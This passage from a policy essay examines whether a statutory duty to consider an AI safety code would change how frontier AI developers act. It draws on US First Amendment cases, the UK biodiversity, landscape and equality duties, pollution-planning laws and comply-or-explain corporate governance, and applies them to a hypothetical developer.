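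A month earlier, the Ninth Circuit had blocked a California requirement that online platforms write reports on the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful speech and on how they would reduce that risk. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, compares this ruling with *X Corp. v. Bonta*. AI developers could cite the earlier ruling against a duty to publish risk assessments, though a state could answer that the risk of a cyberattack does not come from the opinions expressed in speech.

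California has fared better so far in defending an AI disclosure law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, it has required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The AI company xAI argued that the law unconstitutionally forced it to speak and to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In March, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

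Although the judge declined to block the law, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief urging that court to uphold his decision on the free-speech claim. Even a final victory for California might not settle whether a state can compel a developer to give its reasons, because a summary of training data consists mostly of facts. SB 53 looks more open to a free-speech challenge where it requires a developer to publish a justification for materially changing its safety framework.

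An American legislature could reduce the First Amendment risk by requiring developers to publish facts, such as whether outsiders tested a model, for how long and what they found. A bare duty to consider avoids most of that risk because it requires no statement, but outsiders learn nothing from it. The British Parliament could require written reasons because the First Amendment does not restrict it.

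### Choices that decide whether the duty bites

| Design choice | Weak statute | Strong statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the duty | Nobody named | A regulator with technical staff and power to investigate |
| Written reasons | Not required | Required before release, with a director's signature |
| Who sees the reasons | The company | The regulator in full; the public sees which recommendations the company rejected |
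| Test for departing from the code | None | Cogent reasons |
| Penalty | None, or only after harm | Fines for a missing record, inadequate reasons or false statements |
| Foreign developers | Covers companies incorporated in Britain | Covers any developer whose model is available in Britain |

The test for departing from the code may be the easiest of these to overlook. The judge in the Shell case deferred to the directors because section 172 left them to weigh the considerations. A statute that required cogent reasons for departing from the code would require a regulator or court to examine the company's reasoning, even though the company was private. Judges might still be reluctant to overrule a commercial decision, so the statute would work better if it listed some reasons that are never good enough, such as a competitor's launch date.

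A regulator also needs the power to order something specific. An order to "take safety seriously" would be as hard to enforce as the injunction that ClientEarth wanted, but a company can easily tell whether it has obeyed an order to hand over its record of a decision. A daily fine works well when a record is missing, because the fine grows until the company produces one. At the $15,000 a day in California's social media law, the fine for a single violation would exceed SB 53's $1 million maximum after 67 days. A daily fine works less well when the company's reasons are poor, because the company may sincerely believe they are adequate until somebody rules on them.

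Many of the companies that Britain would want to reach are American. A British statute could follow AB 2013, which covers any developer whose system is publicly available to Californians. Section 172 would be a poor basis, because the law of the place of incorporation governs directors' duties. Company law may also do little to make directors obey a foreign court. In the Shell judgment, Trower found that under English law directors owed their company no separate duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that it obeyed the Dutch order. For a company incorporated in Delaware, Delaware law would determine how far its directors' duties required them to obey a British court order.

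A regulator could fine a foreign developer's British subsidiary or, as a last resort, ask a court to block access to its model. Blocking a model would cause the loss of access that Jonathan Reynolds feared, so a developer might reasonably doubt that ministers would allow it. If a developer used a dangerous model only inside its offices abroad, a duty limited to models available in Britain would not apply.

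### Larkfield under each statute

Under the weak statute, Larkfield's one-page record is more than the law requires. Suppose a former employee reveals that the managers wrote it after the launch and had never opened the safety code. The managers have broken the law, but a charity that wants to challenge them cannot easily bring a case. The charity has suffered no injury for which to claim damages, and it cannot seek judicial review because Larkfield exercises no public function.

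The charity might buy shares in Larkfield and rely on section 172, but it would then have to persuade a judge that it was acting for the company's benefit. Even if it did, the directors would have a good defence. Although a rival's launch date was a bad reason for a state laboratory to skip a safety test, getting to market before a rival is an ordinary way for directors to promote their company's success.

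Under the strong statute, the managers must send their reasons to the regulator before the launch, and they know that it will not accept the rival's launch date as a reason. They could wait a month for outside testing, or they could have a separate internal team repeat the most important tests and explain to the regulator why this is an adequate substitute. If they falsely claim that there is a shortage of qualified testers, the regulator can call testers to check. The rival has to satisfy the same regulator, so Larkfield has less reason to fear that it will lose customers by waiting.

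If a month's lead is worth £50 million and the largest fine is £1 million, the managers might still decide to launch and pay the fine. Parliament could raise the maximum fine, or let the regulator stop a release until it has received adequate reasons. With that second power, the regulator could keep Larkfield's model off the market indefinitely by rejecting each explanation, which would turn the duty to consider into something close to a licensing requirement.

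## Measured effects on public bodies

Parliament has rewritten at least two duties on the English countryside that only required public bodies to consider an issue, after critics complained that they were too weak. A third such duty, the equality duty, remains in its original form, and researchers have studied more closely whether it changed what authorities did or only what they wrote down.

### The biodiversity duty

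Section 40 of the Natural Environment and Rural Communities Act 2006 required every public authority to have regard to the purpose of conserving biodiversity. Twelve years later, a House of Lords committee reviewed the Act, taking evidence from councils, conservation groups and government bodies. Its report, *The countryside at a crossroads*, concluded that the duty was "ineffective as it stands".

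Part of the problem was that some officials had not heard of the section 40 duty. Surveys suggested that councils were formally aware of it, but a nature partnership in Lincolnshire told the committee that it often had to explain the duty to senior staff in the relevant departments. Martin Nesbit, a former director at the environment department, which was responsible for the policy, suspected that only one or two of the dozen or so people at senior management meetings there might have known about it.

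Authorities that did know about the duty often had nobody to apply it. Witnesses cited research showing that biodiversity work had been cut by at least 60 per cent, and that only a third of English planning authorities employed an ecologist. Authorities did not have to report their actions, so nobody could count the decisions the duty had changed. Legal challenges did not help much either. In 2008 a judge dismissed a challenge to a warehouse and lorry park on marshland at West Thurrock, calling the duty a "weak one".

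Shropshire's council saw little point in publicising a law that any public body could satisfy by saying it had considered biodiversity and decided to do nothing. In the House of Lords' *Natural Environment and Rural Communities Act 2006 Committee Report Debate* (2018), a peer called "have regard to" a "meaningless concept". That overstates the law's weakness, since English courts have sometimes demanded cogent reasons from bodies with the same duty, but it may have been about right for an ordinary planning department.

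The committee's evidence consisted mostly of opinion. Many witnesses worked in conservation and wanted stronger laws or more money, and nobody compared decisions made before and after 2006. Biodiversity continued to decline, but it might have declined faster without the duty. The committee thought the duty might have had some effect at first by drawing attention to the subject.

There was even less evidence that different wording would work better. Scotland already required public bodies to "further" biodiversity. Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, said that the Scottish wording "did not prove to have any more bite" when tested in planning decisions. The Association of Local Government Ecologists thought a shortage of resources mattered much more. The committee said neither the Scottish duty nor a newer Welsh one had existed long enough to judge, although Scotland's wording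 dates from 2004. It recommended that the government adopt stronger wording only if evidence emerged that such wording worked, but recommended compulsory reporting without that condition.

Parliament did both in the Environment Act 2021. An authority must now consider from time to time what it can properly do to conserve and enhance biodiversity, and must then take whatever action it considers appropriate. Councils must also publish reports. The new section 40 is still partly a duty to consider, but it now requires action too. Measuring its effect will be difficult because the same Act required most new developments to leave habitats in a better state than before. If wildlife recovers near a new housing estate, that requirement may be the cause, rather than section 40.

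### "Seek to further" in protected landscapes

Public bodies in England used to have a similar duty to have regard to the purposes of National Parks and Areas of Outstanding Natural Beauty, which include conserving their natural beauty. Julian Glover's government-commissioned review criticised the wording in 2019, and the charity Campaign for National Parks called it "incredibly weak" in *7 things we learnt from the High Court about National Parks* (2025). Since 26 December 2023, they have had to "seek to further" those purposes instead (LexisNexis, *High Court gives guidance on the new duty*, 2025).

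Mr Justice Mould (2025) gave the first judgment on the new words "seek to further", in a case that the New Forest National Park Authority brought after a planning inspector allowed an appeal. According to the passage quoted in *LURA Returns*, a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, he held that a decision-maker must consider whether a development will leave the park's beauty, wildlife and cultural heritage unharmed. If it will, the decision-maker can grant permission and has done enough to "seek to further" the park's purpose. A developer therefore does not have to improve the park. But the decision-maker has to reach a conclusion about harm, which is a more definite requirement than keeping harm in mind.

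That summer the same judge heard a harder case, in which the countryside charity CPRE Kent challenged the Secretary of State's decision to allow 165 homes at Cranbrook, in a protected part of Kent. Richard Buxton's *National Landscape housing development challenge* explains that Mould held that an authority must do more than weigh the harm against the benefits in an overall balance. It must seek to further the purpose but need not achieve it. Landmark Chambers' *High Court considers duty to “seek to further” the purposes* adds that the duty does not require an authority to refuse permission whenever some harm remains. The Secretary of State had done enough, so the charity lost. The High Court's *Wadhurst Parish Council v Secretary of State for Housing* (2025) records that an inspector who was subject to the new duty also granted two permissions in the High Weald.

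In one clear case, the new wording upset a decision. Transport UK East Anglia wanted to extend a car park in the Dedham Vale, and the Secretary of State ruled that the project needed no environmental impact assessment. The ruling mattered because a project that needs an assessment cannot use permitted development rights, which spare a developer from applying for planning permission. Landmark Chambers' *Secretary of State concedes early legal challenge on new protected landscapes duty* reports that the Secretary of State consented to judgment instead of defending the decision against a legal challenge. The concession sets no precedent and does not settle whether the car park should go ahead, but the challengers might not have won it under the old wording, "have regard".

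All these disputes reached the courts because somebody objected, so they are a poor guide to routine decisions. Officials may have quietly turned down or improved other schemes since 2023. Comparing approvals before and after the change might reveal this, but the government was also raising its housing targets during the period, which could have affected approvals too.

If a statute required Larkfield to "seek to further" the safe release of AI models, its managers would probably have to decide whether skipping outside testing put people at greater risk, and do more than weigh that risk against the rival's launch. They might still be able to skip the testing.

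### What the equality duty produced

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which regulates the equality duty, began by checking documents. In early 2012 it assessed how well more than 1,100 authorities had published equality information, and later that year it searched the websites of 2,010 authorities in England for equality objectives. It also investigated whether the Treasury had met its legal obligations when making decisions in a Spending Review.

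The two large surveys measured procedural compliance, so an authority that published an objective and then did nothing to pursue it would still count as having one. Research on the separate race, disability and gender duties that applied before 2011 covered results more fully. Schools told the polling company Ipsos MORI that those duties had improved pupils' access to facilities, raised their aspirations and narrowed gaps in performance, but the schools were assessing themselves. A study of health authorities found progress in carrying out the duties but concluded that much work remained before this would lead to identifiable changes in patients' health.

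The Home Secretary set up an independent review of the public sector equality duty in May 2012, a year after the duty began. The UK Government's *Public Sector Equality Duty Review* lists its methods as expert roundtables, visits to public bodies, an open call for evidence and commissioned interviews. Dougan (2013), in *Jewel in the crown, or just red tape?*, quotes the review's chairman, Rob Hayward, as concluding that equality was "too important to be tied up in red tape". The review group wanted public bodies to stop doing more than the law required, especially in what they demanded of contractors.

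The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Need for ‘Hard Evidence’ of Public Sector Equality Duty Outcomes* (2013) reports that the group found "little hard evidence" that the duty was improving policies or services. There was plenty of softer evidence that authorities were consulting staff networks and similar groups, but much of it came from equality professionals and other supporters of the duty. Kate Clayton-Hathway, the doctoral researcher who wrote the article, thought it understandable that authorities had started with consultations and policies. But she noted that there was still a gap in research on how the duty affected services, first identified in 2011. Local Government Lawyer reported that the group considered it too early for a final judgement and recommended a formal evaluation in three years. The government agreed to hold one in 2016.

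The commissioned interviews are more informative than the review's conclusion. *Views and experiences of the Public Sector Equality Duty (PSED)* (Arthur, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) drew on 55 written submissions and 47 telephone interviews, covering 91 people from 83 organisations. The sample leaned towards medium and large organisations, and everyone in it specialised in equality or had at least some awareness of the duty.

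They found that organisations responded to the same legal wording in very different ways. Some did a full range of equality work, either because they feared being sued or because they wanted to be the best at it. Others did little, reasoning that the law prescribed no process and nobody was likely to enforce it. A middle group concentrated on decisions likely to affect people. One large council, for example, allowed a short standard paragraph in reports with little relevance to equality and required a proper analysis in the rest.

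Several participants valued the leverage the duty gave equality staff, who could insist on being heard even when senior managers saw no value in their work. This mattered more once budgets were being cut. A safety engineer might gain the same leverage from a duty to consider an AI code. But the equality staff's leverage depended on managers believing the legal risk was real, and some participants thought enforcement had become too weak for that. Others described new equality boards that kept senior managers informed without changing any of the organisation's work.

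### Counting changes in Scotland

The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Effectiveness of the PSED Specific Duties in Scotland* (2018) is the most careful attempt to separate activity from results. Besides having due regard, Scottish authorities must publish "equality outcomes", the results they aim to achieve, at least every four years, and report on progress every two years. This reporting duty is much like the one the Lords committee wanted for biodiversity.

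The researchers selected 120 authorities and could track 80 of them from 2013 to 2017. They read 240 reports and followed 610 outcomes. They counted progress only if an authority had figures or testimony showing that life had improved for a group the law protects. One authority measured whether a consultation was accessible to disabled people by how many copies of its publicity people had requested. The researchers did not count this as progress, because somebody can receive a leaflet without taking part.

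Authorities reported taking some action on 584 of the 610 outcomes (96 per cent), but for 66 per cent of the outcomes they demonstrated no progress that directly affected people. The researchers rated progress as limited for 26 per cent, moderate for 6 per cent and comprehensive for 0.3 per cent (two outcomes). Nineteen of the 80 authorities demonstrated no qualifying progress at any point.

Numerical targets made little difference. Authorities set them for only 25 outcomes, then reported that they had met one and missed two. They did not clearly say whether they had met the other 22. Detailed plans in 2013 did not lead to better reporting later, and one authority that published more than 90 pages on its progress in 2015 published one page in 2017.

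The researchers started with 55 authorities that the Commission had already judged to have good, measurable outcomes, which makes these results worse than they look. But the results may also understate what councils achieved, because the researchers accepted that some might have helped people without collecting the figures to prove it. Their explanation for the poor results was that an authority could satisfy the law "without investing substantially in producing or demonstrating change".

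The study's pay figures show how difficult it is to credit the duty for improvements. Of 148 authorities with at least 150 employees, only 69 published enough data to calculate how the gap between men's and women's pay had changed. The gap narrowed at 47 of them, widened at 21 and stayed the same at one. Nearly half of the reductions were smaller than 2 per cent. Pay gaps were also narrowing elsewhere in Britain, and the study had no comparison group of employers not subject to the duty.

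### The best evidence of a changed decision

The most convincing example comes from one of the councils in Arthur and colleagues' research. The government was abolishing the national system of council tax benefit and reducing the subsidy, so the council had to decide who would pay more. In its equality analysis, the council found little likely effect on most protected groups. It then looked more closely at age and disability and identified about 500 disabled residents of working age who received a higher rate of disability benefit. The new scheme relied partly on incentives to work, but these residents could not work, so they would lose money with no way to earn it back.

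Staff worked out several ways to reduce the loss for the most vulnerable claimants and presented these options to councillors. The council's equality representative told the researchers that the council would not ordinarily have considered this.

This is much better evidence than a published objective, because it identifies the people at risk and the options the duty added. The timing also fits the prediction from the accountability experiments that a duty has more effect before a decision-maker commits. But the account comes from someone whose job was to promote equality, and it does not record what the councillors decided. Arthur and colleagues stressed that they were reporting perceptions and had not done an evaluation.

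Some of the Scottish authorities had stronger evidence of results, but less evidence that the law caused them. One tracked how often minority ethnic candidates succeeded at interview compared with white candidates, and showed how its approach had improved their chances. Another reduced a particular risk of death among older people by making them more aware of it, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission's researchers were confident that the authority's work had caused the reduction. But the authority might have done the same work without a legal duty, since public bodies also run health campaigns for other reasons.

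Together, these cases show that a duty to consider sometimes has an effect, but not how often. Taken alone, the council tax example suggests that the law is useful, while the Scottish totals suggest that it is mostly administrative. The Scottish totals deserve more weight on frequency because they cover 80 authorities, whereas the council was one of a handful of illustrations.

### Comparison groups, and companies

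A better evaluation would compare authorities under a duty with similar ones outside it, but this is rarely possible when Parliament places every authority under the duty on the same day. The full evaluation of the equality duty was set for 2016, five years after the duty began to apply. An evaluator would therefore have had to rely on records from before 2011, when authorities were already under the older race, disability and gender duties.

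Another way to measure the effect of a duty to consider is to compare the nations of Britain. Public bodies in Scotland have had a duty to consider socio-economic disadvantage since 2018, and Wales introduced one later. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Baroness Falkner, who chaired the Equality and Human Rights Commission, described its research on the subject as "fairly inconclusive". Even a clear difference between the nations might be due to their governments' spending and priorities rather than the duty.

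Applying these findings to frontier developers requires more guesswork. A council does not lose residents to a rival if it takes another month to decide. Its councillors answer to voters, people can request its documents, and opponents can seek judicial review. If authorities under that much scrutiny often do only the paperwork, a company that keeps its records private and is racing a competitor has more reason to do the same.

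Some of the public sector's problems would be less serious for AI developers, though. A safety code would apply to perhaps a dozen companies with lawyers and technical staff, so few would be unaware of it, and most would have the experts they needed, unlike the councils that lacked ecologists. The duty's effect would depend more on whether managers were willing to give something up, and councils' behaviour is weak evidence of that. The council that reconsidered its 500 claimants was deciding how to share out public money, while Larkfield's managers would be deciding whether to risk their company's lead.

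## Measured effects on companies outside AI

Unlike councils, factories and listed companies face commercial pressure much as frontier developers do. Governments have imposed several duties on these businesses to plan, consider or explain. Researchers have studied some of these duties using proper comparison groups, which the research on public bodies lacked. The most favourable findings come from studies of American laws on toxic chemicals.

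### Making factories plan

In the early 1990s, fourteen US states began requiring manufacturing plants to plan how they would prevent pollution. Each plant had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. In Massachusetts, a firm that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace them through its plant, evaluate ways of using less, and have a state-authorised planner certify its plan (Coglianese and Lazer, *Management-Based Regulation*, 2003). The firm does not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot see it. This is more demanding than a bare duty to consider a code, because it requires a written analysis, but both leave the final decision with the firm.

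Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences between states as a natural experiment, comparing how toxic releases changed at plants under a planning law with how they changed at plants elsewhere. The data covered just over 31,000 plants that reported their releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register. Comparing changes instead of levels removes the effect of any fixed difference between plants, such as one factory having always been dirtier than another.

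Plants under the planning laws cut their total releases by more than the other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source than to treat the waste afterwards. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that Bennear, in a separate book chapter, found that plants under the laws reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) more than comparable plants. If the laws caused the difference, they reduced pollution without ordering any plant to pollute less.

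A figure in pounds does not show the proportional fall, but *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) gives a rough sense of scale. It followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that state pollution prevention programmes reduced a plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 per cent on average. But it studied technical assistance, education, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report, so its estimate does not measure the effect of a duty to plan.

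Some of the experts at a Harvard conference that Coglianese and Nash describe thought a planning duty might produce its largest improvements years later, because information from a plan takes time to reach the engineers who design the next product or production line. The effect could instead fade once a plant has made the cheapest changes.

### Other possible causes of the fall

States chose whether to pass a planning law, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Their residents may have cared more about pollution, or their officials may have enforced existing rules more strictly. If such pressures were growing when the laws passed, comparing changes across states would not remove their influence.

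Other rules covered many of the same chemicals. Bui and Kapon calculate that substances regulated under the federal Clean Air Act made up about half of releases in the register by weight. Researchers who try to exclude these substances can make mistakes because the register's labels are unreliable. The Act covered all 17 chemicals in one well-known federal programme, but the register marked only two of them as covered. Federal rules would distort Bennear's comparison only if they affected plants in the two groups of states differently, which is possible because the standards usually varied by industry and state.

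States that required factories to write plans also tended to help them. That help might have included a hotline offering free advice on solvents. Some of the improvement in states that did both may be due to the advice. If so, a legislature that copied only the duty to plan would get a smaller effect than Bennear found.

Bennear's method could also understate the benefit of planning laws. Bui and Kapon found that knowledge about preventing pollution spread to plants in other states, mainly within the same industry. If ideas from planning laws spread this way, plants in the comparison group would have improved too.

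Companies also report the figures themselves. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses or makes more than a threshold amount, so it could stop reporting that chemical by falling just below the threshold. Bennear examined whether plants under the laws reported fewer chemicals as well as smaller quantities. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify what companies report. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and penalties affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

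Despite these problems, Bennear's comparison is much stronger than a simple count of improvements, which can credit a programme with changes made before it began. In 1998, for example, the American metal-finishing industry joined the Environmental Protection Agency in a voluntary programme to improve environmental management. The 300 or so participating firms could show that they had reduced their environmental impact since 1992. But Jason Scott Johnston, whose study Coglianese and Nash summarise, found that many of the improvements had happened before the programme began.

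### When a duty to plan is enough

Coglianese and Lazer use "management-based regulation" for laws that require a company to plan for a public goal without fixing the method or the result. A regulator can prescribe a particular technology if companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable. It can set a target, such as a limit on emissions, if it can measure the result. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning duties are most useful where neither of these more familiar kinds of rule works well.

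Frontier AI fits this description well. Developers work in broadly similar ways, but their technology is far from stable, and a regulator cannot measure how far a company has reduced the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. But this only explains why other kinds of regulation would be difficult. Whether a planning duty would work depends on the company's incentives.

Coglianese and Lazer model those incentives in two stages. A company first decides whether to plan, at a cost of *Cp*, before it knows what the plan will reveal. It then decides whether to carry out the plan, which brings it a net payoff of *M* that can be negative. The company's advance estimate of this payoff is *E(M)*. It expects a penalty of *P1* if it does not plan, and *P2* if it plans but does not carry out the plan. It will therefore plan if *E(M)* − *Cp* is greater than −*P1*, and carry out the plan if *M*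 is greater than −*P2*.

With no penalties, a company plans only if it expects planning to pay for itself. Suppose a factory doubts that a cheaper and cleaner solvent exists, so it does not pay anyone to look. If the law requires a search and the factory finds such a solvent, it will switch to save money. Here *E(M)* is too low to justify the search, but *M* turns out to be positive, so a duty to plan is enough to make the factory switch.

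Massachusetts based its law on this theory. The state's environment department describes the aim as helping plants find reductions that "make economic sense for them". In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 per cent of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified through planning. The survey shows that plants can act on their plans, but it counted plants that had carried out only one small project, and some plants might have done the same work without the law.

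A duty to plan has little effect when acting on the plan would lose money. Suppose a month's delay for outside testing would cost Larkfield £50 million and bring it no commercial benefit. *M* is then −£50 million, so Larkfield will run the test only if the expected penalty, *P2*, is more than £50 million. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so if that chance were one in five, the fine would have to exceed £250 million. Under a bare duty to consider, *P2* is zero, because a company that has considered the code may reject it.

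Coglianese and Lazer think companies probably most often have too little reason either to plan or to act. In that case, a regulator must enforce both. American food safety rules do this for meat processors, which must identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records that inspectors can read. The regulator also tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. But Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the companies' plans. A regulator that receives an AI developer's safety analysis could easily lack the expertise to evaluate it too.

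Forcing companies to act on whatever they find can also discourage them from looking. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company with a 10 per cent chance of discovering, through planning, a change that would save it $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000 to the company, so it will plan if doing so costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of discovering a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator would make the company carry out at a cost of $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the company prefers not to plan. A developer that had to fix every danger its tests revealed would likewise have a reason to test less, unless the law also required the tests.

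### Comply or explain in British boardrooms

The UK Corporate Governance Code recommends how listed companies should run their boards, and companies must either comply or explain why they haven't. It covers matters such as how many directors should be independent and who should set executives' pay, so outsiders can usually see whether a company has followed it.

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, examined how 245 large non-financial companies responded to eight provisions of an earlier version of the code between 1998 and 2004. Counting each provision once per company per year, companies followed the provision in 8,712 of 10,288 cases, or 84.7 per cent.

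Average compliance with a provision rose every year, from 76.7 per cent at the start of the period to 91.4 per cent at the end. More than 90 per cent of companies departed from at least one provision in 1998, compared with 44 per cent in 2004. The share of companies giving executive directors contracts or notice periods of no more than a year rose from 35 to 80 per cent. This change had a practical effect, because executives with shorter contracts can expect smaller payments if the company dismisses them.

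The study had no comparison group of companies outside the code, and investors were taking more interest in governance after Enron collapsed in 2001. However, the two largest increases were in provisions that were missing from an earlier code or less demanding in it, as one would expect if the new code itself was changing what companies did.

The explanations were much weaker. Companies gave no reason for 17 per cent of their departures, although the code required one. The researchers counted an explanation as good if it mentioned specific circumstances that an outsider could verify, whether or not it made business sense. For most provisions, about 90 of every 100 observations showed compliance, two a departure with a specific explanation, six a departure with a vague one, and two a departure with no explanation.

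Reuters, for example, said in 1999 that it had not identified a senior independent director because it considered the appointment unnecessary at present, which gave investors no argument to assess. GlaxoSmithKline gave a better explanation in 2002 for keeping longer notice periods for its executives. It said these helped protect its intellectual property and described the restrictions that departing executives would be under, so investors could decide whether they agreed.

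Companies seldom improved a weak explanation and tended to repeat it every year until they started following the provision. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the journal version of the study, likewise reports frequent use of standard explanations and identifies problems with monitoring and enforcement.

### Do investors read the explanations?

Comply or explain relies on shareholders to judge a company's reasons for departing from a code. Arcot and colleagues suspected that shareholders paid little attention to those reasons. They compared shares in companies that followed the code or gave specific reasons for departing from it with shares of similar risk characteristics in companies that gave vague reasons or none. The first group's returns were over 12 percentage points a year higher. The researchers argued that such a large gap could not have lasted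 if many investors had been using the explanations to choose shares. They had not controlled for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, so the true gap may have been smaller.

The supermarket company Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and gave poor explanations or none. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company was doing well. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, it issued its first profit warning in 106 years, and three more soon followed. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. Investors did change the company's conduct, but only after they were losing money. With a dangerous AI model, waiting for visible harm would defeat the purpose of the code.

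Investors who read little may still put pressure on companies by objecting to any departure from the code. *From principles to prosperity*, an article published by the Institute of Directors, argues that large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and have few people to discuss governance with them, so a company that departs from the code risks criticism however good its reasons are. The writer once supported comply or explain but now thinks it is out of date.

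The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the code, has for years been concerned about poor explanations. Its chairman said that 94 per cent of companies met all, or all but one or two, of the provisions in 2014, but he also announced a review of companies' explanations (Hinks, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*, 2015). The explanations seemed to have improved by November 2025. *Governance reporting* (2025), an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that the FRC found companies were giving "clear, meaningful and context-specific" explanations.

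The FRC's latest review, *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), is less positive. It reports that 39 of the 100 companies in its sample departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before. Some companies explained the risks of their approach and how they were reducing them, but the explanations varied in quality and still needed to improve. The increase does not necessarily mean that governance got worse. This was the first review under a new version of the code, and smaller companies, which the FRC assessed separately for the first time, departed slightly more often.

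The code can also prompt companies to prepare for a new recommendation. Provision 29, which makes boards more accountable for risk management and internal controls, applies to financial years starting from January 2026. The FRC (2025) reported that more than half of the sample mentioned the provision. A year later, 92 of the 100 companies reported preparing for it. These are the companies' own accounts, and preparation may amount to little more than hiring consultants.

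### Section 172 and modern slavery statements

Since 2019, large British companies have had to publish an annual statement describing how their directors had regard to the matters listed in section 172 of the Companies Act. The governance code asks listed companies for a similar account of board discussions. Compliance is hard to assess because a statement can be accurate without showing whether those matters affected any decision.

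In 2026, the FRC found this problem in governance reports generally. The reports too often stopped at what a board had reviewed, discussed or decided, and did not explain what had changed as a result. Some did explain this, particularly reports on boards' dealings with shareholders. The finding concerns board decisions as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about section 172 statements. The Scottish equality reports had a very similar weakness, since public authorities described plenty of activity but seldom showed that anyone had benefited.

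The Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires commercial organisations with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. An organisation may lawfully state that it has done nothing. If it publishes no statement, the Secretary of State can ask a court to order it to publish one, but the Act sets no fine. Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss reviewed the Act for the government and reported in 2019 that, by one estimate, around 40 per cent of eligible companies were not complying at all.

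That is a high failure rate for a duty that a company could meet with a few honest sentences. It suggests that many companies neglect even procedural duties when they do not expect anyone to check. The estimate does not show whether the Act reduced exploitation. A company may know little about the workers employed by its suppliers' suppliers, and publishing a statement does not prove that it has investigated.

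### How frontier AI compares

| Duty | Can outsiders measure the result? | Does acting save the company money? | Who checks? | Who reads the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution planning laws | Largely, from reported releases | Sometimes, by reducing waste | In Massachusetts, an authorised planner certifies the plan | Anyone can read release data; the Massachusetts plans are confidential |
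| Comply or explain | Yes, for most provisions | Not usually | The FRC reviews a sample | Investors, who notice departures more than reasons |
| Section 172 statements | Hardly at all | Varies | The FRC reviews some company reports | Shareholders and campaigners |
| Modern slavery statements | Hardly at all | Seldom | Ministers can go to court | Campaigners and some buyers |
| Bare duty to consider an AI safety code | Tests, yes; catastrophic risk, no | For some measures | Nobody | Nobody outside the company |

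Pollution-prevention planning and comply-or-explain are the two duties with the best evidence of changed conduct, and their results are also the most visible. A few cases studied with different methods cannot prove that visibility caused the change, but the pattern fits Bui and Kapon's finding that some penalties worked only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

If the law made Larkfield disclose the steps it took, outsiders could verify that it had followed some of an AI safety code's recommendations, such as independent testing. They could not measure how much safer the testing had made the model, whereas they might be able to weigh a reduction in toxic waste. Larkfield might therefore concentrate on recommendations that are easy to observe, such as commissioning a short test, and neglect harder work that nobody can measure.

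A frontier developer also gains from some safety measures. Better security protects both the public and the company's model weights, so a duty to consider security advice might lead managers to make an investment they had overlooked. Coglianese and Lazer expect a duty to plan to be enough when a company benefits in this way. Delaying a launch is different because the public receives much of the benefit while the company bears the cost.

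Many participants at the Harvard conference thought the most significant environmental improvements required large capital investments or a markedly different business strategy. They doubted that management-based strategies alone could lead to such changes. For an AI developer, accepting a slower pace of releases would be a comparable change.

A duty merely to consider safety codes does not provide for inspections, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' consent. The cleanup of the Charles River in Boston suggests that enforcement can make a public goal much more effective. In a study summarised by Coglianese and Nash, Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson found that the Environmental Protection Agency's goal for the river focused managers' attention on water quality. The goal also led the agency to concentrate its inspections and enforcement there, and Ray and Segerson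 argued that this enforcement played a major role in improving the water.

Companies also differ in how much they care. In Robert Kagan's study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, which Coglianese and Nash also describe, companies ranged from "true believers" that went beyond the law to "environmental laggards" that resisted even their basic obligations. The more committed companies performed better. A duty to consider safety codes might work well at a developer whose managers already wanted to be careful, although that developer would need it least.

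Investors may be less useful to AI safety than they were to corporate governance. A Larkfield shareholder could reasonably worry that a weak board will waste the company's money, but might worry more about a month of outside testing. Customers may have stronger reasons to ask for testing. Ford and General Motors have required their suppliers to adopt environmental management systems, and Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities about the effects of such demands. Facilities that adopted a system because a customer required it reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, spills and leaks than those with no system. The two groups' reports did not differ significantly in other areas, and the survey relied on managers' own accounts.

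If large buyers of AI models made similar demands, and could see the test results, *M* could become positive for Larkfield without any fine.

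## What frontier developers have done under soft duties

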